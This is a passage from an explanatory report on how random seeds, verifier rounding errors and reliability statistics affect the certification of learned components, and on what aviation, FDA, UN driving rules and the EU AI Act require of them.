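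Le and Cao's figures allow a rough estimate of the drop. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For frost at ε = 0.0006, that gives 62.1 + 1.54 × 5.9, or about 71%. To find how much of the 9-point advantage would carry over to new images, let r be the correlation between the two halves of the test set. The share that carries over is then about 2r/(1 + r), or 47% for r = 0.311:

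| | Digits, ε = 0.008 | Mars frost, ε = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten networks | 22% | 62% |
| Expected result of the best, on the images used to choose it | 54% | 71% |
| Expected result of the same network on new images | 53% | 66% |

Choosing the best seed appears to gain 32 points for digits, and about 31 of them are real. For frost, about half of the apparent gain is luck, though the chosen network is still likely to be somewhat better than average.

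Jordan found a similar contrast in accuracy when adapting two language models to recognise whether sentences have the same meaning. With BERT-Base, the 15% of runs that did best on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Training was unstable for the larger BERT-Large, and the estimated true spread between its runs was 2.08 points, ten times that of BERT-Base. Trying several seeds and keeping the best is therefore worthwhile for BERT-Large but not for BERT-Base.

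The remedy is again to choose the network on one set of images and estimate its performance on an untouched one. For example, the developer might run the verifier on all ten networks with 1,000 images, pick the best network, and then run the verifier on that network with 1,000 fresh images. If the verifier proves 660 of them, the estimate is 66%, give or take 3 points, and is not biased by the earlier selection. With a limit of five minutes per image, the final check takes at most about 83 hours on one machine. If the developer dislikes the result and switches to the runner-up, the second set has become part of the selection, so the developer needs a third set to estimate the runner-up's performance.

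Both sets have to resemble the conditions of use. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, accuracy on clean photographs did not predict accuracy on altered ones, so a network chosen on clear-weather pictures may be no better than the others in fog. Le and Cao also recommend large and varied sets of unseen images.

When a developer retrains a model that was selected from several seeds, reusing the seed does not carry over the original's lucky result. The developer should expect an average result and repeat the selection. Methods that reduce the variation in accuracy between seeds would help only if they also reduced the variation in certified robustness.

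### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but real computers round. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the problem with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to the output of their neurons:

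SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the function always gives a larger result for a larger x. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an x of 15 gives 0.9375, but an x of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994, so a proof that assumes the function never decreases would be wrong for the network as the computer runs it. Counterexamples can also fail when the network is implemented. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C code, none of the 11 known counterexamples to two of the safety properties still worked.

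They then tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which analyse the code itself and take rounding into account. On 912 tasks, the tools gave the right answer 11% of the time on average, gave the wrong answer 3% of the time, and otherwise reached no verdict, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. The tools also could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. Le and Cao cite the 3% figure as evidence that verification results can be incorrect, but alpha-beta-CROWN was not among the eight tools, so the figure doesn't measure how many of their own proofs are wrong.

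The competition provides more direct evidence. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 2,575 main-track tasks without a recorded error (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This is a good record, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no tool refutes counts as correct. The designer of one group of tasks built the networks from logic puzzles with known answers, but scoring tools against such answers was still only a plan for future competitions.

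The organisers also found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machines and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance changed 433 proofs in the main track from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from one tool, SobolBox, and none from alpha-beta-CROWN.

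For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions used for checking and changed the rule so that a tool earns full points for a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 10⁻⁴, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. They accept that the status of cases very close to the boundary still depends on implementation details.

Rounding errors of this size are very unlikely to explain a spread of 28.9 points between seeds. The hardware's speed could affect Le and Cao's figures more, since a faster machine completes more proofs in five minutes. Le and Cao used a quarter of a newer graphics processor to approximate the competition's machine.

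An aircraft's onboard computer may not round as the verifier assumes, but the developer can allow for this by requiring a slightly stronger proof. If every class score on the onboard computer is within e of the exact score, the verifier has to show that the winning class leads by more than 2e. This extra margin would be negligible for differences as small as the 0.0000007 that Valot and colleagues measured in their helicopter tests, but the proof needs a value of e that holds for every permitted input, not just for test samples.

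## Should seeds be fixed or varied in testing and in service?

Proofs of robustness cover only small changes to particular images, so most evidence about a learned component still comes from tests. The developer has to choose seeds for those tests and, if the component also draws random numbers in flight, decide how to seed it there. A fixed seed makes a failure easy to repeat, but fresh seeds are much more likely to reveal a rare failure.

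### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose that a component fails each test with probability p, and that the result of one test has no bearing on the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a component passes all n tests, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below a given limit, provided a component exactly at the limit would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. With p at the limit, setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

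For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The formula also applies to training, where each test is a complete training run with a randomly chosen seed and a failure is an unacceptable network. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, 59 acceptable networks out of 59 support the claim that at least 95% of seeds give acceptable networks. With 58 runs the figure is 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold.

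The 95% refers to how reliably the trial rejects bad training processes. A process in which more than 5% of seeds are bad would pass less than 5% of the time. The probability that the process in question is good need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a good process was before the trial.

The developer has to choose the number of tests in advance. A plan that tolerates one bad network needs 93 runs instead of 59. Suppose the developer plans 59 runs but will add 34 more if one fails, and will accept one failure in 93. A process with 5% bad seeds then has about a 7.5% chance of approval.

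### Failure rates too low to test

When failures are measured per hour, a component with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). The usual limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing with 95% confidence that a component meets it takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That would mean running one copy for about 342,000 years, or 1,000 copies for 342 years, without changing the model.

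In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways round this problem and found none that would work for flight control. They considered a system that processes ten inputs a second and is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means it can fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. At that failure rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

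Testing faster than real time helps if the system is mostly idle in service. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 1.3 years. This doesn't carry over to a flight-control computer, which has no such idle time between inputs.

Redundancy seems more promising, but its benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, at least two fail together only about 3 times in a trillion, so a majority vote would be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers also cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each program fails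 once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

The same caution applies to Daedalean's four networks, which are harder to call independent than programs written by different people because they learned from the same photographs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even independently built programs fail together, partly because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

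Littlewood and Strigini defend the 10⁻⁹ target. Meeting it would still leave a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. Because each aircraft has many critical systems, the target is not excessive. They also note that the requirement for civil aircraft excludes software faults. Aviation authorities therefore rely on the development process for software and don't ask anyone to demonstrate the figure by testing.

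Whether this is good enough is still disputed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the debate after 20 years. They had summarised DO-178B's approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this summary a caricature. Other engineers had cited the same arithmetic to defend DO-178B, arguing that an authority can't reasonably ask for an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices give better assurance are disagreeing about probabilities, whether or not they write the numbers down.

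They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can afford, and cheap computing has extended it by making very large simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the test software and the program that judges the answers are correct. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability with it is very difficult.

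### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis lets an assessor count evidence besides test results, such as careful design or experience with similar systems. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each failure rate seems before testing, and updates it with the test results.

This helps little if the assessor begins with no opinion. For that case, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours:

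t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

They apply similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an assessor with no other information should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is weak evidence for conventional software, because a company completes few comparable projects. Retraining a small network takes much less effort, and after 59 successes in 59 runs the formula gives 60/61, or about 98%. But the figure applies only to runs of the same process, and success means only that each network passed its tests. If each network was tested only to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the 59 runs give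 no information about failure rates of one in a billion.

A serious difficulty is that few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic version. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, the developers' target, and needs to show that it is at most b, a looser limit. In the worst case, a good system is only just good enough, with a failure probability of ε, and a bad one is only just too bad, with a failure probability barely above b. After n failure-free tests, the confidence that the system meets the limit is then

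θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, the number of tests depends heavily on where the assessor starts:

| Confidence beforehand that the target is met | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a target ten times stricter, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence still needs 830 million hours of testing. A 10,000-hour test would raise that confidence only to about 90.00008%, so almost all of the confidence would have to come from the assessor's prior belief.

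This explains why conservative Bayesian studies can seem both hopeful and discouraging. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make road testing of autonomous vehicles feasible, but only for an assessor who already has fairly high confidence in the vehicle. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much testing is needed without that confidence. In its example, to support a claim that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly with probability 99%, an assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. An assessor who commits to only three features of that prior distribution, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861.

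One failure raises these totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found that keeping the failure in the count and assuming the fix changed nothing is more conservative than fixing the fault and restarting the count from zero. For a neural network, the usual fix is retraining, which produces a different network. The old network's successes then no longer count in favour of the new one, but the failure is still evidence about the process that produced the old network.

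### What a fixed seed hides

Suppose a component draws random numbers in flight, and in one scenario, such as a landing towards a low sun, 1 seed in 1,000 leads to a harmful output. A developer who always tests this scenario with seed 42 has a 99.9% chance of having picked a harmless seed. If so, the component passes every rerun because the draws never change, and running the test 3,000 times is no better than running it once.

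With a fresh seed each time, the chance that at least one of 3,000 tests reveals the fault is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The developer can make this mistake unknowingly. Test software often resets the random number generator before each test so that results don't depend on test order. If it always resets to the same value, 3,000 passes may cover 3,000 scenarios but only one set of random draws.

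Developers can also test many seeds on too few scenarios. Suppose that 1 scenario in 100 is dangerous, and that in those scenarios 1 seed in 10 gives a harmful output. Each test with a new scenario and a new seed then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so 3,000 such tests have a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the developer instead runs the 3,000 tests as 30 scenarios with 100 seeds each, the chance falls to about 26%, because the 30 scenarios will probably not include a dangerous one. Repeating one scenario with many seeds is worthwhile when engineers already have reason to worry about that scenario.

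Even when the component is an ordinary frozen network, the simulator that tests it may have a seed, which determines the weather, the light and the other traffic. If that seed never changes, each new version of the network is tested on the same scenarios, and developers who keep correcting the failures they see will eventually overfit the network to them.

### A new seed for every test, written down

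Developers can vary the seed to find faults and still reproduce the faults they find. The test software can draw a new seed for each test and save it before the test begins, together with the scenario and the exact version of the model. If the component fails, an engineer reruns the test with the saved seed. The rerun may still differ from the original if the arithmetic or the library has changed.

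Different seeds should produce unrelated sequences. Bertrand and colleagues list statistically independent sequences and exact repeatability among the basic requirements for simulation. Seeding tests with 1, 2, 3 and so on can be risky with some generators, because neighbouring seeds may produce related numbers. One solution is to draw all the test seeds from a separate, well-tested generator and archive its starting state. An authority that suspects a developer of choosing convenient seeds could supply this starting state after the developer has frozen the model.

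Rerunning a saved seed after a repair is not enough to show that the repair worked. Suppose that seed 817 exposed a fault, and the engineers retrain the network or change the order in which the component uses its random numbers. Seed 817 may then give the component different draws, or the component may respond differently to the same ones. If the fault still occurs for 1 seed in 1,000, the test with seed 817 will probably pass anyway. To show that the repair worked, the engineers need to test about 3,000 fresh seeds in the same scenario. Old seeds are more useful for checking changes that should leave the output exactly as it was.

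### Seeds in service

The effect of fixing the seed in flight depends on when the software resets the random number generator. If it does so only at power-up, the numbers used for a given image depend on how many the component has already drawn, so the same photograph could get different answers on a short flight and a long one. If the software resets the generator before every image, the component becomes a fixed function of its input, and engineers can test it as they would an ordinary frozen network.

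The drawback of a fixed seed is that every aircraft repeats the same errors. Suppose the fleet meets the landing towards a low sun 1,000 times, with images so alike that the seed determines the outcome. With one fixed seed, there is a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. With a fresh seed each time, one error is expected on average, and the chance of none is about 37%. The average number of errors is the same under both policies, but with a fixed seed they all fall in a rare case that affects the whole fleet.

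A fixed seed can also make errors last longer within a single flight. If the component processes ten images a second with fresh draws, an unlucky draw usually affects one image, and software that averages over time can compensate for it. A fixed seed applies the same unlucky draw to each similar image, perhaps for the whole approach. Fresh draws don't help when the image itself causes the error, and no run-time seed policy removes the errors that aircraft share because they carry the same weights.

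A fixed seed is therefore reasonable if the developer can test the component with that seed on most of what it will encounter. Such thorough testing is unrealistic for a camera on a landing aircraft, so a varying seed is probably safer there, provided that the aircraft records each seed used.

EASA expects applicants to record enough data to explain an AI-based system's behaviour after the event. For accident investigation, the data should allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs accurately. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power. EASA's suggestions for this objective cover inputs and outputs but not the state of a random number generator. Recording inputs and outputs is sufficient for a deterministic component, but an applicant with a random one should also record the generator's state.

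Recording the random number generator's state takes little storage compared with recording the images. Saving the full state of the Mersenne Twister for ten images a second fills about 90 megabytes an hour. At the same rate, Daedalean's 12-megapixel images would fill about 430 gigabytes an hour, assuming one byte per pixel and no compression. With Philox, the recorder has to store only one key per flight and the counter's value for each image.

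Investigators can use the recorded seed to repeat the failure. They can also run the same images with 3,000 other seeds and count the harmful outputs. If 1,500 runs produce one, the scenario itself is dangerous and the authority may have to restrict flights at once. If only three do, the failure was rare for that scenario, and the response can be more measured. Without the recorded seed, a failure that occurs for 1 seed in 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the component was not involved.

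Operational records also help to estimate failure rates, but only if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned action. A log may record that the monitor was wrong, but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a hazard. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They suggest recording the software version, inputs and operating conditions for each decision. Some errors remain hard to classify, because once the car has braked, engineers can only simulate what would have happened otherwise.

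### Predictable seeds and faulty generators

If the software takes its seed from the clock or the flight number, an outsider may be able to predict its random numbers. A defence such as randomised smoothing is then vulnerable, because its guarantee is valid only if the noise is independent of the image, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose the image to suit it. A seed fixed across the fleet has the same weakness once someone extracts it from one aircraft. The developer can avoid this by drawing an unpredictable seed for each flight and restricting access to the log.

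A secret seed gives no protection if the generator is faulty. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied the effects of tampering with the generator used for randomised smoothing. On small photographs, tampering could make the certified radius up to 81 times too large, so the component appeared far more robust than it was. Accuracy changed little, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.

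The researchers report that the randomness tests published by the US standards institute NIST failed to detect the tampering, though the detailed results are less alarming. The version behind the 81-fold error failed several of the tests. Subtler versions could pass on short samples, but they inflated the radius by more than half for fewer than 10% of the images compared. Three of the tests caught every version on samples of a million bits. NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for those three, so an authority could reduce the risk considerably by requiring much longer samples.

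Passing such tests would still not be enough, because NIST designed them for cryptography, where the main requirement is that nobody can predict the next number. Smoothing also needs numbers that follow the right bell curve, which software produces by transforming the generator's raw output. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend running several tests on the noise the component actually uses, since no single test reliably caught every problem. They want official standards to include such checks.

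Their scenario requires access to the software or hardware that supplies the random numbers, which would be hard to get on an aircraft under configuration control. However, a generator with a secret weakness, promoted by the US National Security Agency, once became part of an official standard and the default in a widely used security library. A programming error could also distort the noise, and the same tests would help to find it.

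### When the formula does not apply

All these calculations depend on independent tests. Fresh seeds make the component's random draws independent, but not the test scenarios. Successive camera images on one approach are nearly identical, so if one causes a failure, the next probably will too. Suppose 3,000 test images come from 30 approaches with 100 images each, and the component is either right or wrong throughout an approach. The developer then has only 30 independent tests. Even if all 30 pass, the component could fail on up to 9.5% of approaches, at 95% confidence.

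Records from service have the same problem. In a sample log that Salako and Muhammad constructed for their monitor, six successive decisions cover a car's approach from about 25 to 21 metres behind what appears to be the same object. Tens of thousands of decisions may therefore represent far fewer separate encounters. Salako and Muhammad accept that treating decisions as independent is only an approximation.

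Salako and Zhao describe other reasons why failures cluster. An initial error may corrupt the software's internal state and make later errors more likely, or conditions may gradually worsen, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence. Their analysis allows the assessor to express doubt about independence. Surprisingly, a test without any failures then sometimes gives less confidence than one with a few. This is probably because a long run of successes could mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests were too alike to reveal a fault, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that the tests were not all alike. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, so an assessor should check the effect of the assumption instead of simply adding a safety margin.

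The tests must also match the conditions of use. If 1% of approaches are in fog and the component always fails in fog, its true failure rate is at least 1 in 100. A developer who runs 3,000 tests in clear weather could see no failures and claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. More seeds or more clear-weather tests would only make the false claim look stronger. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to predict reliability in one environment from reliability measured in another.

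As a safeguard against changing conditions, EASA asks applicants to design the system so it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed. This would help with the fog if the monitor detected it, but not with a difference that neither the developer nor the monitor can identify.

Evidence collected in service doesn't have to be shown to represent service conditions, which is a reason to introduce a component gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to limit the number of vehicles at first and allow more as failure-free operation accumulates. Ten aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 30,000 hours in the first year. If the component didn't fail in that time, the evidence would support a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 hours at 95% confidence. That bound is still 100,000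 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, so the crew or a separate monitor would have to be able to catch the component's errors during that year.

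## What medicine, road transport and EU law ask for

Outside aviation, regulators focus on how the finished product performs and mostly leave the choice of seeds to the developer. But their rules on what developers must describe, measure and record still affect how developers handle randomness.

### Medical devices: an equivalent model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. Its fullest advice on machine learning, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), is still a draft. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules.

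The draft recommends a description of the model "sufficiently detailed to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The developer should explain how the data were divided and give the training method, learning rate, loss curves and origin of any pretrained model. The recommendations on model development and validation do not mention random seeds.

The FDA does not define "equivalent", but the word suggests similar performance, not identical weights. This is close to statistical repeatability, except that nobody has to train the second model. Whether two networks count as equivalent may depend on the property being compared. Le and Cao's digit networks, for example, had similar accuracy but very different certified robustness.

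The draft is stricter about the finished model. Developers should report any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, and assess its effect on safety. The FDA wants to be sure nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test results. In clinical studies, developers should also record the "version or state" of the device used for each patient. For a component that draws random numbers, this could reasonably include the generator's state, though this isn't in the draft.

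### Repeated measurements on the same patient

The FDA uses "repeatability" and "reproducibility" to describe measurements, not training. In the draft, repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, such as the same operator and device. Reproducibility is how closely they agree under different conditions chosen in advance, such as different operators and devices.

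Suppose software calculates a risk score from a recording of a patient's heartbeat. A nurse records the same patient several times, reattaching the electrodes each time. A frozen network gives the same score for the same recording, but the scores still vary because the recordings differ. The FDA suggests splitting this variation by source and reporting the standard deviation for each patient.

If the software also draws random numbers, its variation adds to that of the recordings. If the recordings contribute a standard deviation of 3 points and the random draws contribute 4, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. The study would show only the total. To measure the software's contribution, the developer has to run the software repeatedly on one stored recording.

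Under the draft, some devices don't need such a study, for example because repeated X-rays would harm the patient or because the patient's condition keeps changing. Neither reason applies to rerunning software on stored data, so a regulator could ask for that test on almost any device with a random component.

### What a confidence interval covers

The FDA generally wants the developer to set a performance goal in advance and show that a 95% confidence interval, not just the average, meets it. The draft's example is fictional software that screens for a heart condition. The software detects 4,200 of 5,000 patients who have the condition, a sensitivity of 84%, with a confidence interval from 82.9% to 85%. It passes because the goal is a lower limit of at least 75%.

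This interval accounts for the limited number of patients, but not for the seed. It is correct for the frozen network the FDA is reviewing, but too narrow to predict the sensitivity of a retrained one. If sensitivity has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, the interval for a new network trained in the same way is roughly 81% to 87%, because the seed may have raised or lowered the sensitivity of both the old network and the new one.

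Several of the draft's other recommendations deal with problems that also affect tests of random components:

- When a test includes several observations of each patient, the developer should allow for the similarity between them. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, as it would be for successive images from one landing approach.
- Test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and the FDA suggests at least three US sites in different regions.
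- If the software rejects poor-quality inputs, the developer should also calculate its performance as if it had got all of the rejected cases wrong.

The last recommendation would be a useful check on randomised smoothing, which abstains when the vote is close. A classifier that abstains on 12% of images and is right on 95% of the rest gives a correct answer for only about 84% of all images.

### Retraining under an approved plan

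The FDA can approve some future versions of a model before they exist. The developer describes the intended changes, and how it will make and test them, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need one. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, unlike the draft on AI devices.

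A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The new model has to meet acceptance criteria that the developer set in advance, so its weights don't have to match those of any earlier run.

This is close to what Durand of Joby Aviation wanted for aircraft, which was periodic updates without full recertification. The FDA also has a reason to care about the training process, because it is accepting models it has not seen. Results from many seeds would therefore be good evidence for a plan, though the acceptance tests on each new version would still be the main evidence.

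Those tests are weaker if the developer can keep retraining until a network passes. Suppose an unacceptable network has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries ten seeds, all ten networks are unacceptable, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, require a record of the failures, and reserve fresh test data for the chosen network.

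### Generative devices with variable answers

In November 2024, the FDA asked its advisory committee about devices that use language models and other generative systems. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee described earlier devices as largely deterministic and generative ones as probabilistic. It did not ask developers to remove the randomness, but recommended measuring repeatability, reproducibility and error rates before approval. It also said it may be important to tell users that an answer might not be reproducible.

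In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper states that it is not draft guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the paper in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

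The paper proposes ten elements for testing a device before clinical use, one of which covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility. For this element, developers would run the same case repeatedly, reword the question, change the order of the information, and hold long conversations. They would test the complete device as patients or doctors will use it, not just the language model inside.

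If a device fails to recommend emergency care in 1% of its answers to a particular case, testers need to run that case 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The FDA has not decided how many runs it would want. Innolitics reports that one of the paper's 26 questions is how to set sample sizes for clinical studies.

The agency is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the developer monitors it closely in use. The consultancy Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has campaigned for the change since 2024, and its clients would benefit from it.

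Monitoring provides evidence that no earlier test can, but it finds a failure only after the device has given a patient or doctor a bad answer. Relying on monitoring is therefore easier to justify for a device that explains a low-risk condition than for one that starts stroke treatment. The FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts, and by how much harm a wrong answer could do, would allow that distinction. The proposal comes closer than anything else the agency has published on AI devices to accepting random behaviour in use if the probability of failure is bounded, but it does not yet include a bound.

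When developers rent a language model from another company, the supplier may change it without notice. Innolitics suggested rerunning a test set every night to detect this. If the model is deterministic and the software is fixed, any changed answer would be a warning, but a random model's answers change every night, so the developer has to compare error rates. On 1,000 cases, a model with an average error rate of 2% would make 20 errors a night on average, with a standard deviation of up to 4.4 from random draws alone. One night with 30 errors would be suspicious but not conclusive, whereas a week averaging 30 would be strong evidence of a change.

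Another option is to keep the random component out of the decision. Innolitics describes a device from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol. The wording can vary, but the protocol can still be tested conventionally. The developer must still show that the language model passes the patient's answers to the protocol correctly.

### The UN rules on automated driving

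On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is No. 185 in the final documents, and its scope includes cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries have six months after notification to object to a new UN regulation, so this one is not yet in force in early December 2026. A parallel Global Technical Regulation serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

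Both texts centre on a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the draft's other main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, report serious events in service, and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data. None of these requires training to be reproducible or a driving system to be deterministic.

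The drafts also set no single performance threshold. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A simple threshold would be hard to use partly because failures are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driving system does no worse, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to drive that far.

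Much of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria under the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* summarises a companion text that uses examples to explain the requirements, including the requirements on simulation.

A fixed seed lets an engineer replay a simulated near miss, but it can't show that the simulator resembles the road. Track tests never repeat exactly, so the comparison between simulator and track has to be statistical. Suppose a car stops an average of 3.2 metres short of an obstacle in 20 runs on a test track, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If one simulated run gives 3.9 metres, the simulator may be wrong, or that seed may have produced slightly unusual conditions. If 1,000 seeds give an average of 3.3 metres and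 a similar spread, the simulator looks credible for this manoeuvre.

In a safety case, a manufacturer could use any of the four approaches to randomness. If a learned planner chooses routes at random, the manufacturer could argue that a conventional monitor rejects dangerous choices and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessor would have to judge this argument without a common numerical limit. This flexibility suits new designs, but two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

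### Industry standards for road vehicles

Two voluntary standards help manufacturers build such arguments. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard. UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, and its third edition appeared in 2023.

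ISO/PAS 8800 deals with three sources of danger: inadequate outputs from the AI, systematic errors in its development, and random hardware faults. A frozen network that always misses a certain pedestrian produces an inadequate output. One that misses the pedestrian on one run in 100 is harder to classify, because it fails randomly even though its hardware is working correctly. It is most sensible to treat these misses as inadequate outputs with a measured probability. Using the methods for random hardware faults would be risky, because repeated runs of one network often don't fail independently.

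UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass/fail limits on performance. It also requires manufacturers to choose indicators that show, in service, whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For a randomised planner, one indicator might be how often the monitor rejects its choice. If the safety case assumes one rejection per 1,000 miles and the fleet records five, the manufacturer has to reconsider the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

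Both standards require the developer to justify the evidence it chooses, including any from exact reruns or from training with many seeds.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements apply directly to many medical devices. For cars and aircraft, the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA has been preparing its own rules.

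Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The phrase "in those respects" refers to the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a system can comply without producing repeatable outputs if its error rate stays acceptable. A stricter reading is possible, because the article also calls for resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system. An inspector might call two different diagnoses for the same scan an inconsistency, and would have a good case if the difference affected treatment.

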